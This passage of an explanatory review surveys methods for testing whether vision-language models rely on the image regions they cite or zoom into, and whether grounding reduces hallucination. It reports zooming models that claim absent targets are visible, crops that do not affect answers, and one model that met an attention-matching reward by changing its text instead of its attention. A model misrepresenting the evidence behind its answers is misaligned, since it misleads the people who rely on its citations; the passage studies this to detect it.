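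Inside the language model, each patch and word has a representation, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads move information between these representations. For each word, a head gives a weight to every earlier word and patch and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so each word it writes has 784 sets of weights, and a researcher could draw each set as a different heat map.

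| Method | What researchers do | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Record the weights from the answer to the patches | Where the heads read from |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the representations | Whether they contain a piece of information |
| Ablation | Replace some representations with neutral ones | Whether the answer needed them |
| Causal tracing | Copy representations from one run into another | Whether they are enough to change the output |
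| Head masking | Set the output of chosen heads to zero | Whether the task needs those heads |

Attention maps and probes only observe the model. The other methods intervene in it, as a test of reliance must.

### Why attention alone doesn't establish reliance

An attention weight shows how much a head reads from a patch, but not what it reads or whether later layers use it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the relevant image among several, and separately by how much information about that image they pass on. Only 35 to 47 heads appear in the top 100 of both rankings.

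Some patches also attract attention whatever the question is. *AnswerMap* (2026) lists these "sink" patches among the reasons that attention is a poor explanation. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) found that, compared with an even spread of attention, Qwen3-VL-8B gives 1.20 times as much to patches along the image border and 6.64 times as much to one area at the top left. The regions people mark as relevant are mostly nearer the centre.

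Information can also reach the answer indirectly, as when a word in the question picks up information from the bakery's sign in one layer and passes it to the answer in a later layer. A map of attention from the answer to the patches would miss this route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the routes by copying representations between runs on different images. With natural photographs, 96.7% of cases used the direct route from the patches when the question was about what an object is, but 89.9% went through the text when it was about where an object is.

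Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked attention maps against a masking test on chest X-rays. They asked models whether a finding was present, greyed out small squares of the image one at a time, and recorded how much each square affected the answer. If attention showed what mattered, it would have a clearly positive correlation with these effects. The correlation was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0.06 for MedGemma on a second dataset. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect to compare its attention with.

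These correlations use attention averaged over all heads in the middle layers, which could hide a few heads that do track the evidence. Covering one small square of an enlarged heart also leaves most of the heart visible. But the problem also appears outside X-rays. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B's attention to objects in a scene correlated at −0.34 with how much each object affected its description.

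### Attention on the evidence, but a wrong answer

Attention is more informative if you choose the right layers. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention with regions that people had marked as evidence. They measured how often a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random patch from elsewhere, where 50% is chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this was 68.5% across all layers and 79.5% across the later half. It rose to 85.2% when they smoothed out isolated spikes and used only the best tenth of the layers, which they identified from a small annotated sample.

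Their main finding is that the later layers attend more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer is wrong. In one example, the model refuses to answer although it attends to the relevant text. To test whether making this signal explicit would help, they darken the parts of the image that get little attention, by up to half, and give the model the altered image. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four datasets that mostly involve reading text in documents, receipts and photographs.

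| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Its own |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Its own |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Its own |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Its own |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL |

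The average gain is 5.7 points. For technical reasons, half of the models received highlights based on Qwen2.5-VL's attention, so their gains show that the highlights help but not that these models had already found the evidence. The other four models, which used their own attention, gained 5.5 points on average, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen2.5-VL's highlights.

A useful control would highlight an equal area elsewhere. *InCue* (2026) has a similar control in a related experiment, which leaves the image unchanged and gives the model a second copy of the representations it has already computed for the relevant region. This improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results by 1.0% to 4.7%, while copying the same number of representations from another region or from the whole image improved them by at most 1.6%. The model therefore had useful information about the region that it wasn't fully using.

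### How many errors occur although the evidence was there

Attention on the right patches doesn't prove that the model has extracted the right information from them. A model could attend to a red traffic light without representing its colour. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested for the information itself. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, then examined the errors.

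The probe treats each patch's representation as if the model were about to write a word from it, and ranks the whole vocabulary. If "red" ranks above the other colours at the patches that show the traffic light, that suggests the model has encoded the colour. A small classifier combines these rankings across layers, and another checks whether the representations also identify the object. In both models, the patches come before the question, so their representations depend only on the image.

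The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20 of 100 errors, and in 80 of them after noise weakens the object. If the probe finds none at least 80% of the time when evidence is truly missing, then at most 25 of the errors can lack evidence, since 80% of 25 is 20, and at least 75% must have it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

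The probe could predict an object's colour even if the representations don't contain it. For example, it might favour "red" at the patches of a fire engine because fire engines are usually red. The probe also gets the object's location from the annotations, whereas the model has to find the object itself. "Encoded" therefore means that a classifier can recover the information when given the object's location.

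Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention to the object's patches at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of error. However, it also made nearly 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

### Replacing an object's patches

To test whether an answer needs an object, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, used mean ablation. They replaced the representations of the object's patches with the average over all patches in the image, which removes what is specific to the object but keeps the numbers in a normal range. They then measured the effect on the correct answer:

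effect = log p(correct answer) − log p(correct answer, object replaced)

For 3,500 questions about everyday photographs, they repeated this at each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and kept the largest effect. On questions that mainly require finding an object, the effect averaged 0.98 when the model had answered correctly and 0.49 when it hadn't. An effect of 0.98 cuts a probability to 38% of its original value, and 0.49 cuts it to 61%. Correct answers therefore depended more on the object than incorrect ones did.

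Questions about relations between objects showed a small difference in the other direction, with 0.89 for correct answers and 1.12 for wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that access to the right object harms the model on these questions. Their measurements don't support this, because the effect is always measured on the correct answer, even when the model gave a different one. When the model answered wrongly, replacing the object still made the correct answer less likely, so the object had been helping, though not enough for the model to get the question right.

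A small ablation effect doesn't prove that the model ignored the image either. On questions such as "Is the chain black or yellow?", the effect was only about 0.3, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the model's 89% accuracy mainly to language patterns. Yet when they replaced the image with plain grey or noise, the model kept only 51% of that accuracy. This left it with about 46% correct answers, no better than choosing between two options at random. The answers therefore depended on the image, but the ablation largely failed to detect this.

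They also blocked the answer from attending directly to the object, one layer at a time. For correct answers on object-finding questions, the effect was only 0.07. This is consistent with the indirect routes through the text, but ablation would be expected to have a larger effect anyway, because replacing a representation affects every later layer, whereas an answer blocked at one layer can still read from the object at the next.

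### Tracing the effect of each patch

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction, by restoring information instead of removing it. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to vision encoders. They ran a model on a clean image and on a corrupted copy, then repeated the corrupted run with one patch's representation restored from the clean run. The score for that patch is the share of the lost performance that it brings back:

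score = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If a model's match between image and phrase is 0.30 for the clean image, 0.20 for the corrupted one and 0.25 after restoring a patch, that patch scores 0.5 because restoring it recovers half of the drop. Each patch's score was then compared with the patch's IoU with the annotated box around the object.

The correlation was 0.06 for CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and between −0.02 and 0.09 for larger vision-language models. Some patches with a strong effect did not overlap the object. This may be partly because the encoder mixes information between patches.

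IoU is a poor measure for single patches. A patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size has an IoU of only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues give a patch with a score of 0.72 and an IoU of 0.049 as an example of poor overlap, but that patch could be entirely on the object. The share of the patch that falls inside the box would be a better measure. The study is also preliminary, with only 100 samples for CLIP, so it's weak evidence that the important patches are usually outside the box.

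### The few heads that locate things

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that particular attention heads matter for pointing. The researchers had models locate described objects and ranked every head by how much attention it gave to the correct object while the model wrote its bounding box. They then disabled the top 20 heads, 1.7% to 2.6% of the total. As a control, they disabled 20 random heads.

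The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO and of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about objects' attributes.

| Model | Boxes: normal | Random heads off | Top heads off | Answers: normal | Random heads off | Top heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
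| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 54.4 |

The models still wrote valid box coordinates, but they put the boxes in the wrong places because they could no longer find the object.

Park and colleagues used attention to choose the heads, then disabled them to test whether they matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, disabling the top ten heads ranked by attention from the output, as they did, cut box accuracy to 33.4%. When they ranked heads by attention from the words of the prompt instead, disabling the top ten left it at 80.5%. Both sets of heads attended to the right object, but the model depended far more on the first, so attention alone does not prove that a head matters.

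The researchers identified these heads using only boxes, but disabling them also lowered accuracy on all seven question-answering benchmarks tested. The model therefore uses some of the same heads to write boxes and to answer questions. This makes it more plausible that a cited box reflects how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the same region for both.

Finding a region and reading it also seem to be separate steps. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) had a model report a letter from a particular place in an image, and copied an internal representation from a run on one image into a run on another. When the representation was copied at layers 23 to 29, the model reported the letter in the second image at the place selected in the first run, so at those layers the representation held a location. When it was copied at layer 30 or later, the model reported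 the first image's letter, so by then the representation held the content.

### What this means for region citations

A model can have the evidence, cite it correctly and still give the wrong answer, as with the misread notice on the bakery's door. The model located the right region, but then it misread the content or something else overrode the reading. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where attention is on the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute. A wrong answer with a correct box is therefore not necessarily a reason to improve the image encoder or train more on boxes.

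A model can also use evidence that it doesn't cite. In the simulated videos tested by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, for every model, hiding the annotated evidence had a larger effect than hiding the cited boxes, so the boxes left out some of what the answers depended on.

Training a model to make its text match its attention may not fix this. Berger and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B when the two heads they monitored attended to the objects mentioned in its reasoning. Accuracy across 25 benchmarks was 64.3, slightly above the 63.5 from the same training without that reward. But the model mostly changed what it wrote, making its reasoning about a third shorter and referring to larger regions. On the same text, the two heads put 46.2% of their attention on the mentioned regions in both the old and new models. The average across all heads in that layer rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%. A model's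 text can therefore match its attention better because it mentions regions that are easier to attend to.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have compared the box a model writes for its own answer with the image patches the answer depended on. The studies by Gupta and colleagues and by Kumar S and colleagues used boxes from annotators. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) uses coordinates written by a model and shows that Molmo-7B's attention follows them most closely in its middle layers. This shows where the model attends while it points, but not what an answer depends on. *OmniTrace* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It traces statements back to their sources in the input, and the sources it identifies affect the output more than those the models cite themselves.

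Anyone with an open model could run the missing experiment like this:

1. Use questions with annotated evidence, and have the model write its answer first and its box second. The box then can't influence the answer.
2. Divide each image into an 8 by 8 grid. Replace the patch representations in one cell at a time with the image's average, before the first layer of the language model. Record how far the log probability of the model's own answer falls, even if that answer was wrong.
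3. Calculate how much of the total fall comes from cells inside the cited box, then divide by the box's share of the image. If a box covers 5% of the image but accounts for 40% of the effect, the effect is 8 times as concentrated there as it would be if it were spread evenly.
4. Do the same for equal-sized boxes on other objects, for the annotated evidence, and for a box that a different model draws when given the same question and answer.
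5. Replace the whole box at once, then everything outside it, because changing single cells can miss evidence that appears twice.
6. Repeat a sample with changes to the pixels instead, in case the encoder has already spread the information to other patches.

The box from a different model is the most informative comparison. If it matches the important patches as well as the first model's box does, the first model's box may show where the evidence is, but it adds nothing about how that model reached its answer. The grid takes 65 short runs per question, or 65,000 for 1,000 questions, and none of them require the model to generate new text.

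A sensible place to start is with questions where the region clearly matters. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) keeps only cases where editing the annotated regions changes the prediction and editing the background doesn't.

Some test images could also be designed so that the answer reveals its source. For example, an image editor could put ROSSI on the bakery's sign and BIANCHI on its awning. If the model answers "Rossi", it almost certainly read the sign, so the important patches and the box should both be there. If the box is around the awning, the citation is wrong about where the answer came from. Comparing the answer with the box doesn't require the model's weights, so this check would also work on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

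## Checking models that box or zoom into regions while they reason

Some models can enlarge part of an image before they answer. OpenAI's o3 popularised this method, often called thinking with images, in 2025. Suppose a user asks when the bakery closes, and the only clue is a notice on the door that is 36 pixels wide. The model works in a loop:

1. It receives the photograph and the question, and starts to reason in text.
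2. It requests a crop by writing the coordinates of a box around the notice.
3. An ordinary program cuts out that region, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input as a new image.
4. The model continues its reasoning. It can request another crop or give its answer.

Enlarging helps because the model processes images in patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, the notice spans fewer than three patches in the photograph and about 20 after an eightfold enlargement. If the service shrank the photograph before the model received it, cropping from the original also restores lost detail.

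A product can show these crops to readers as evidence, but a model can request a crop and still answer without using it, because the whole photograph stays in its input. The crops look more convincing than a box written after the answer because they enter the input before the model answers.

### What the usual reward pays for

Developers usually teach zooming by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a reward such as:

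reward = correct answer + valid format (+ overlap with a reference box)

The last term is optional because it requires someone to mark the right region. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes 12 attempts at a question about the bakery's sign, which is legible without zooming. Nine attempts give the right name, but only four of those zoomed in on the sign. The other five zoomed in on bare pavement and read the sign in the full photograph. If the reward depends only on the answer and format, all nine get the same reward, so training reinforces the pavement crops as strongly as the useful ones. If the question were about the tiny notice, attempts that cropped the pavement would mostly fail, and the same reward would favour good crops. Whether the model has to read its crops therefore depends on the training questions.

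Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, say this kind of reward leads models to produce crops that are irrelevant or leave out part of the evidence. They note that the problem is worse with easy questions.

### Swapping the crop for another one

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three zooming models, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, used the content of their crops. All three are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions came from V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs.

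The researchers kept each model's output up to its first request for a crop. They returned either a crop centred on the target object or a random crop without it. A judge model checked whether the next reply treated the target as visible. The table gives percentages and includes FaithTwI, the researchers' own model.

| Model | Visible target reported as absent | Absent target reported as visible | Recognition accuracy |
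|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

Half of the crops contained the target, so a model that always reports the target as visible, or always as absent, scores 50%. DeepEyes almost always reported it as visible, while CodeV tended to report it as absent. A paper that gave only one of the two error rates (missed targets or false detections) could make either model look excellent.

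PixelReasoner reported the target as visible in 95.1% of entirely black images, far more often than in random crops. Perhaps this is because a random crop shows something that conflicts with that report.

The photograph was still in the input, so some of these replies may have described it instead of the crop. Those replies would be less absurd, but a product that showed the crop as the source of the answer would still mislead its readers.

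The models' own crops often missed the target too. Four people checked a sample of first crops and found the target in 66.3% of DeepEyes's, 52.4% of PixelReasoner's and 67.5% of CodeV's. When PixelReasoner's own crop missed the target, the model still reported the target as visible 91.9% of the time, so tests with random crops understate how often it makes this error. The human labels matched the judge model's on 95.6% of the replaced crops.

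Zooming did little for accuracy. Across V* and two sets of high-resolution images, it raised the three models' scores by at most 3.0 points, and it lowered DeepEyes's score on V* from 83.8% to 81.8%. (PixelReasoner zoomed on only 41% to 76% of questions, which limited how much it could gain.)

For 88.0% of questions, DeepEyes gave an answer in its first stretch of reasoning, before it received a crop, and its final answer was nearly always the same. In one case, it wrote that a cart was green and chose the option "green" before zooming in. Early answers can't explain the other two models' errors, because PixelReasoner gave one for only 21.8% of questions and CodeV for 8.2%.

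### How DeepEyes's false claims grew during training

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training with its released code and tested the model every ten steps. The training was meant to teach zooming, but over 80 steps it also raised the model's accuracy on V* without zooming from 71.9% to 83.3%.

Meanwhile, the share of absent targets the model reported as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%, and the share of visible targets it reported as absent fell from 24.6% to 0%. With equal numbers of both kinds of crop, recognition accuracy therefore fell from about 62% to 50%. A developer tracking only the model's answers would have missed this decline because the answers steadily improved.

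Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two trends are connected: as the model gets better at answering from the whole photograph, fewer training questions require a crop, so the reward does less to encourage reading one. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Training on questions that still need the crop

FaithTwI's training keeps replacing questions that the model no longer needs to zoom in for. It works like this:

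1. A segmentation model, SAM 3, finds objects of at most 64 by 64 pixels in large images. A vision-language model writes questions about their details and discards any it can answer without the image. This produces about 13,000 questions, most with a known correct crop.
2. The model first learns from 1,000 worked examples. Some answer directly, some zoom in, some recover after a crop that misses, and some search and then conclude that the question can't be answered. After each crop, the text states whether the target is visible.
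3. During reinforcement learning, the current model answers each candidate question with the photograph alone, and again with the correct crop added. The question is used only if the crop raises accuracy by a set minimum.
4. The model then gets the photograph without the correct crop and has to decide whether and where to zoom.
5. A correct answer earns 0.9. A correct answer without zooming earns another 0.2, but only if at least 6 of the 12 attempts at that question were right and at least 3 of those didn't zoom.

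A question is useful for training if the correct crop makes the model much more likely to answer it correctly, for example 80% of the time instead of 30% with the photograph alone. If the model later reaches 78% without the crop, zooming can add little, and the question is no longer used for training. Of the questions checked, 22.6% passed this test.

The bonus for not zooming keeps the test accurate. A model that always zooms gets little practice at answering directly, so its score without the crop would be too low and the test would let easy questions through. With the bonus but no question selection, however, the model used zoom in fewer than 1% of its attempts by step 24.

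About 7.5% of the training questions have no answer because the researchers edited the photograph to hide the evidence. Other photographs have the same kind of edit in a place that doesn't affect the answer, so the model can't treat every edit as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

FaithTwI answered 90.1% of V* questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On HR-Bench 8K, a set of very high-resolution images, it scored 77.3% with zooming and 71.5% without. This 5.8-point gain is better evidence that the crops are useful than any result from the three older models.

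Removing parts of the method shows which ones matter. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Absent target reported as visible | Recognition accuracy | HR-Bench 8K answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2 | 94.5 | 77.3 |
| No question selection and no bonus | 7.4 | 91.9 | 71.9 |
| No worked examples | 96.3 | 51.9 | 73.3 |

Selecting questions, the paper's main idea, improved answers on HR-Bench 8K but added little to recognition accuracy. Most of that accuracy depends on the 1,000 worked examples, which teach the model to write exactly what the test checks. A model could learn to describe its crops accurately and still take its answers from the whole photograph. The version without selection or the bonus also scored 90.1% on V*, so that score isn't evidence that either one helps.

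### Rewarding better crops

Another approach is to reward the crop directly. *From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Visual Rationale Learning, which adds a reward for overlap with a reference box to the usual rewards for the answer and format. A crop earns a reward if its IoU with the reference box is above a threshold and a penalty if it is below, with a bonus for closer overlap. The method averages the total over the crops and penalizes repetitive zooming.

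The method also assigns credit to each crop separately. Training reinforces good crops more than bad ones when an attempt succeeds, and penalizes bad crops more than good ones when it fails. In the bakery sign example, a crop of the pavement would no longer get full credit for a correct answer.

The threshold was hard to set. At 0.5, nearly every early crop earned a penalty, and the model went back to answering without zooming. At 0.2, vague crops earned rewards and quality suffered. Wang and colleagues therefore started with a lenient threshold and gradually raised it. On V*, their model answered 90.4% of questions correctly, and its crops covered 87.3% of the reference region. They report 89.1% accuracy and 57% coverage for DeepEyes.

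This coverage score doesn't penalize size, so a crop of the whole photograph would get 100%. More importantly, a model may crop the right place and still not use what the crop shows. CodeV's training also rewarded zooming into the correct region, yet the model reported 87.9% of visible targets as absent.

Liu and colleagues reward good crops without any reference boxes:

reward = correct answer + valid format + 0.5 × sufficiency × compactness

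Sufficiency is 1 if a separate model can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Compactness is the average amount of cropped image across all attempts at the question, divided by the amount in this attempt, capped at 2. If the average is 1,000 image tokens, a sufficient crop of 500 gets an extra 1.0 and one of 2,000 gets an extra 0.25. An insufficient crop gets nothing extra, however small it is.

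Without the compactness term, the model learned to crop the entire image twice. With the term, its crops were sufficient for 75.9% of V* questions, compared with 59.4% for DeepEyes and 41.0% for PixelReasoner. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the model for zooming at all, as PixelReasoner does, sufficiency was 7.9%, compared with 28.8% for a reward based only on the answer and format.

Results differ on whether models keep zooming when only the answer and format earn rewards. Wang and colleagues' model stopped zooming, although 87.6% of its answers were still right, while Liu and colleagues' model still made 1.4 crops per question. Much of the difference probably comes from how training began. Liu and colleagues first trained their model on 2,700 examples of zooming. Wang and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning, where clumsy early crops made answers worse and the model learned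 to avoid them. FaithTwI also started from examples, and without selection or the bonus it still used zooming in 98.3% of attempts. Training on examples first seems to keep models zooming, whether or not the crops are useful.

### Whether a wrong crop changes the answer

To test the model's reliance on the crops, Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the image and left the reasoning text unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the crops and inserted a mistake into the text. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

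| Model | V*: wrong crop | V*: wrong text | HR-Bench 8K: wrong crop | HR-Bench 8K: wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| PixelReasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 | −0.55 | −3.16 |
| Model trained for sufficient crops | −3.66 | −17.80 | −1.66 | −16.88 |

Wrong crops had no statistically significant effect on DeepEyes or PixelReasoner, but comparing this result with the effect of wrong text isn't fair. The mistake inserted in the text named a specific wrong option, which pushes the model towards that option, while a wrong crop only removes a second view of something still in the photograph. The unchanged text may also have already contained the answer, as it usually does with DeepEyes.

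The last row is a warning for anyone who plans to train on a reward for sufficient crops. The crops became much better evidence, but replacing them lowered the score by only 3.66 points on V* and by less on HR-Bench 8K. A reader could confirm more answers from these crops, even though the model's answers mostly didn't depend on them. Across the models and tasks, Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between better crops and more accurate answers.

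Larger general-purpose models seem to depend more on the images they get back. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 1,200 problems that are hard to solve from a caption alone. The models could request crops, highlights, labels or extra lines, which a separate image editor produced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Text reasoning only | Requests written but not carried out | Edited images returned | Corrupted images returned |
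|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

The edited images rarely helped, and only o3 did slightly better with them than with text alone. Corrupting the images still changed 32.7% to 54.2% of answers, depending on the model. Some of those answers might have changed on a second run anyway, so the accuracy drop of 0.9 to 4.5 points is stronger evidence that the models relied on the images. The drop averaged more than 10 points in 3D scenes, where the models had to track objects and their positions. A model can therefore rely on an intermediate image even when that image doesn't improve its answers.

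These results don't necessarily contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Yan and colleagues designed the corrupted images to look natural and mislead, and the models wrote new reasoning after receiving them. The image editor also made many mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' requests scored at least 0.96 for relevance, but the edits scored only about 0.6 for matching the request. A program that cuts out a rectangle doesn't make these mistakes, so crops may help more than the edited images did.

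The study also scored how much the later reasoning used information from the returned image. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest score, 0.87, but the fewest correct answers, so text that refers to a crop is weak evidence that the crop improved the answer.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) tries to make models use visual evidence without zooming. It first trains a special token, written before the reasoning, to put most of its attention on the annotated evidence. It then hides the evidence and finds the words in the model's response whose probabilities change. Correct answers get a bonus if the model attends to the image more than twice as much at those words as at the others. However, the bonus counts attention to any part of the image, not just the evidence.

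Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.3% on seven benchmarks after this training, compared with 47.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. To find out why, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash responses to geometry and other maths problems. It checked which visual facts each response stated correctly, and which of those the response then used correctly in solving the problem.

| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Correct answers |
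|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% |

Vision-SR1, whose training rewards accurate descriptions of the image, stated the most facts but used only half of them. The paper concludes that using facts matters more for accuracy than stating them, but its numbers make this doubtful. The share of all facts that a response both stated and used (the product of the first two columns) is about 41% for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and *Faithful-MR1*. Their accuracy differs by 18.6 points, so something else must explain most of the improvement. The measure also covers only what the model wrote, which may not match how it reached the answer.

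### Checks to run before trusting a displayed crop

Most of these checks also work on a closed model if you supply the crop tool yourself, because your program can then return a different crop from the one specified in the tool call.

1. Turn zooming off and compare accuracy on your own questions. If it hardly changes, the crops are adding time and cost but few correct answers. Look separately at the questions where the model did zoom.
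2. Look for an answer in the text before the first crop. If there is one and it never changes, the product shouldn't present the crop as where the answer came from.
3. Show people the crops without the photograph and ask them to answer the question. Record the size of each crop, because a crop of the whole image will pass easily.
4. Replace the first crop with a correct one in half of the runs and a wrong one in the other half. Report both error rates from the audit of DeepEyes. Use some wrong crops from close to the target as well as random ones.
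5. Replace every crop in a run with a random patch of the same size, and compare the final answers with those from an unaltered run. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) uses such patches as a control. Replacing only the first crop isn't enough here, since a good model will notice the mistake and zoom again. Repeat the unaltered run as well, to see how many answers change by chance.
6. Hide the region in the photograph itself, so that it is missing from every crop too. As in any masking test, hide an equal area elsewhere as a control.

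Average accuracy doesn't show whether the crops affected the answer in a given run. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models with and without zooming, corrupted all the crops in a run, and replaced single crops while keeping the earlier steps fixed. Even where zooming raised overall accuracy, the crops had no effect on the answer in many individual runs.

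The last two checks can give different results. If the answer stays the same when you replace the crops but changes when you hide the region in the photograph, the model relied on the region but didn't need the enlargement. The crop still shows readers a useful place to look.

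## Measuring whether grounding reduces hallucination

Many developers hope that grounding will reduce hallucination. A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not bear out, such as "a woman walks her dog past a bakery" when there is no dog in the street. Researchers who report that grounding reduces hallucination may have made any of three changes to a system:

- Training on grounding tasks. The model practises finding regions during training, but afterwards writes ordinary text.
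- Writing regions while answering. The model has to give a box for the dog when it mentions one.
- Checking finished claims. A separate detector looks for the dog, and a program deletes the phrase if the detector doesn't find one.

Showing that one of these helps doesn't show that the other two do. For example, a detector can correct errors in captions from a model that can't point to image regions.

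### Two ways to count invented objects

The standard yes-or-no test is POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and measures accuracy. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) describes the three ways POPE chooses objects that are not in the image. Random questions use any object from the dataset, popular questions use the most common ones, and adversarial questions use objects that often appear alongside what is in the image.

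CHAIR instead scores captions that the model writes freely. A program looks for words that name any of the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a large photograph collection, and checks them against the labels for that image. It produces two scores:

- CHAIRi = invented object mentions / all object mentions
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIRs depends heavily on caption length. If each object mentioned has a 5% chance of being invented, 10% of captions that mention two objects will contain at least one invented object, compared with 34% of captions that mention eight. A model can also lower both scores by naming fewer objects, so reports should also include coverage, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions.

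POPE and CHAIR can disagree because they test different behaviour. POPE scores yes-or-no answers about whether a given object is in the image, so the result depends partly on how readily the model says "yes". CHAIR scores captions, where the model chooses which objects to mention. A model may answer "no" when asked about a dog and still write "dog" in a caption where the word fits the sentence well.

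Both tests usually use MSCOCO images, which most models have trained on. Geigle and colleagues therefore adapted CHAIR to Objects365, an image collection with 365 kinds of object, by matching phrases on meaning instead of exact words. Their models invented 3–5% of the objects in short captions on MSCOCO and 12–17% on Objects365. The measure may cause some of that increase, since a longer list of objects gives the program more chances to match a phrase to the wrong one.

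Unlike those two tests, FaithScore checks colours, counts and relations. A language model splits the caption into single statements, and a question-answering model checks each one against the image. Mistakes by the second model therefore affect the scores.

### Adding grounding tasks to training

In June 2024, Geigle and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without grounding tasks. They used three language models, Vicuna 7B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-3-mini. For Vicuna, they also tried a second connector, a resampler that compresses the image into 32 vectors. The base versions learned from about 420,000 captions and 170,000 yes-or-no questions. Other versions added one or both of these tasks:

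- Referring expressions (640,000 examples). The model writes the box for a description, or the description for a box.
- Grounded captions (150,000 examples from Flickr30k Entities). The model writes a caption with a box for each object.

The models learned to point to image regions. After training on both tasks, the three models with the ordinary connector drew the correct box for 71.5% to 73.7% of the descriptions in RefCOCO, and the one with the resampler did so for 42.2%. The table shows how the percentage of invented objects (CHAIRi) changed in ordinary captions on Objects365.

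| Model | Short captions: base | Short: both tasks added | Long captions: base | Long: both tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| Vicuna | 12.4 | 12.6 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Vicuna with resampler | 15.8 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 35.1 |

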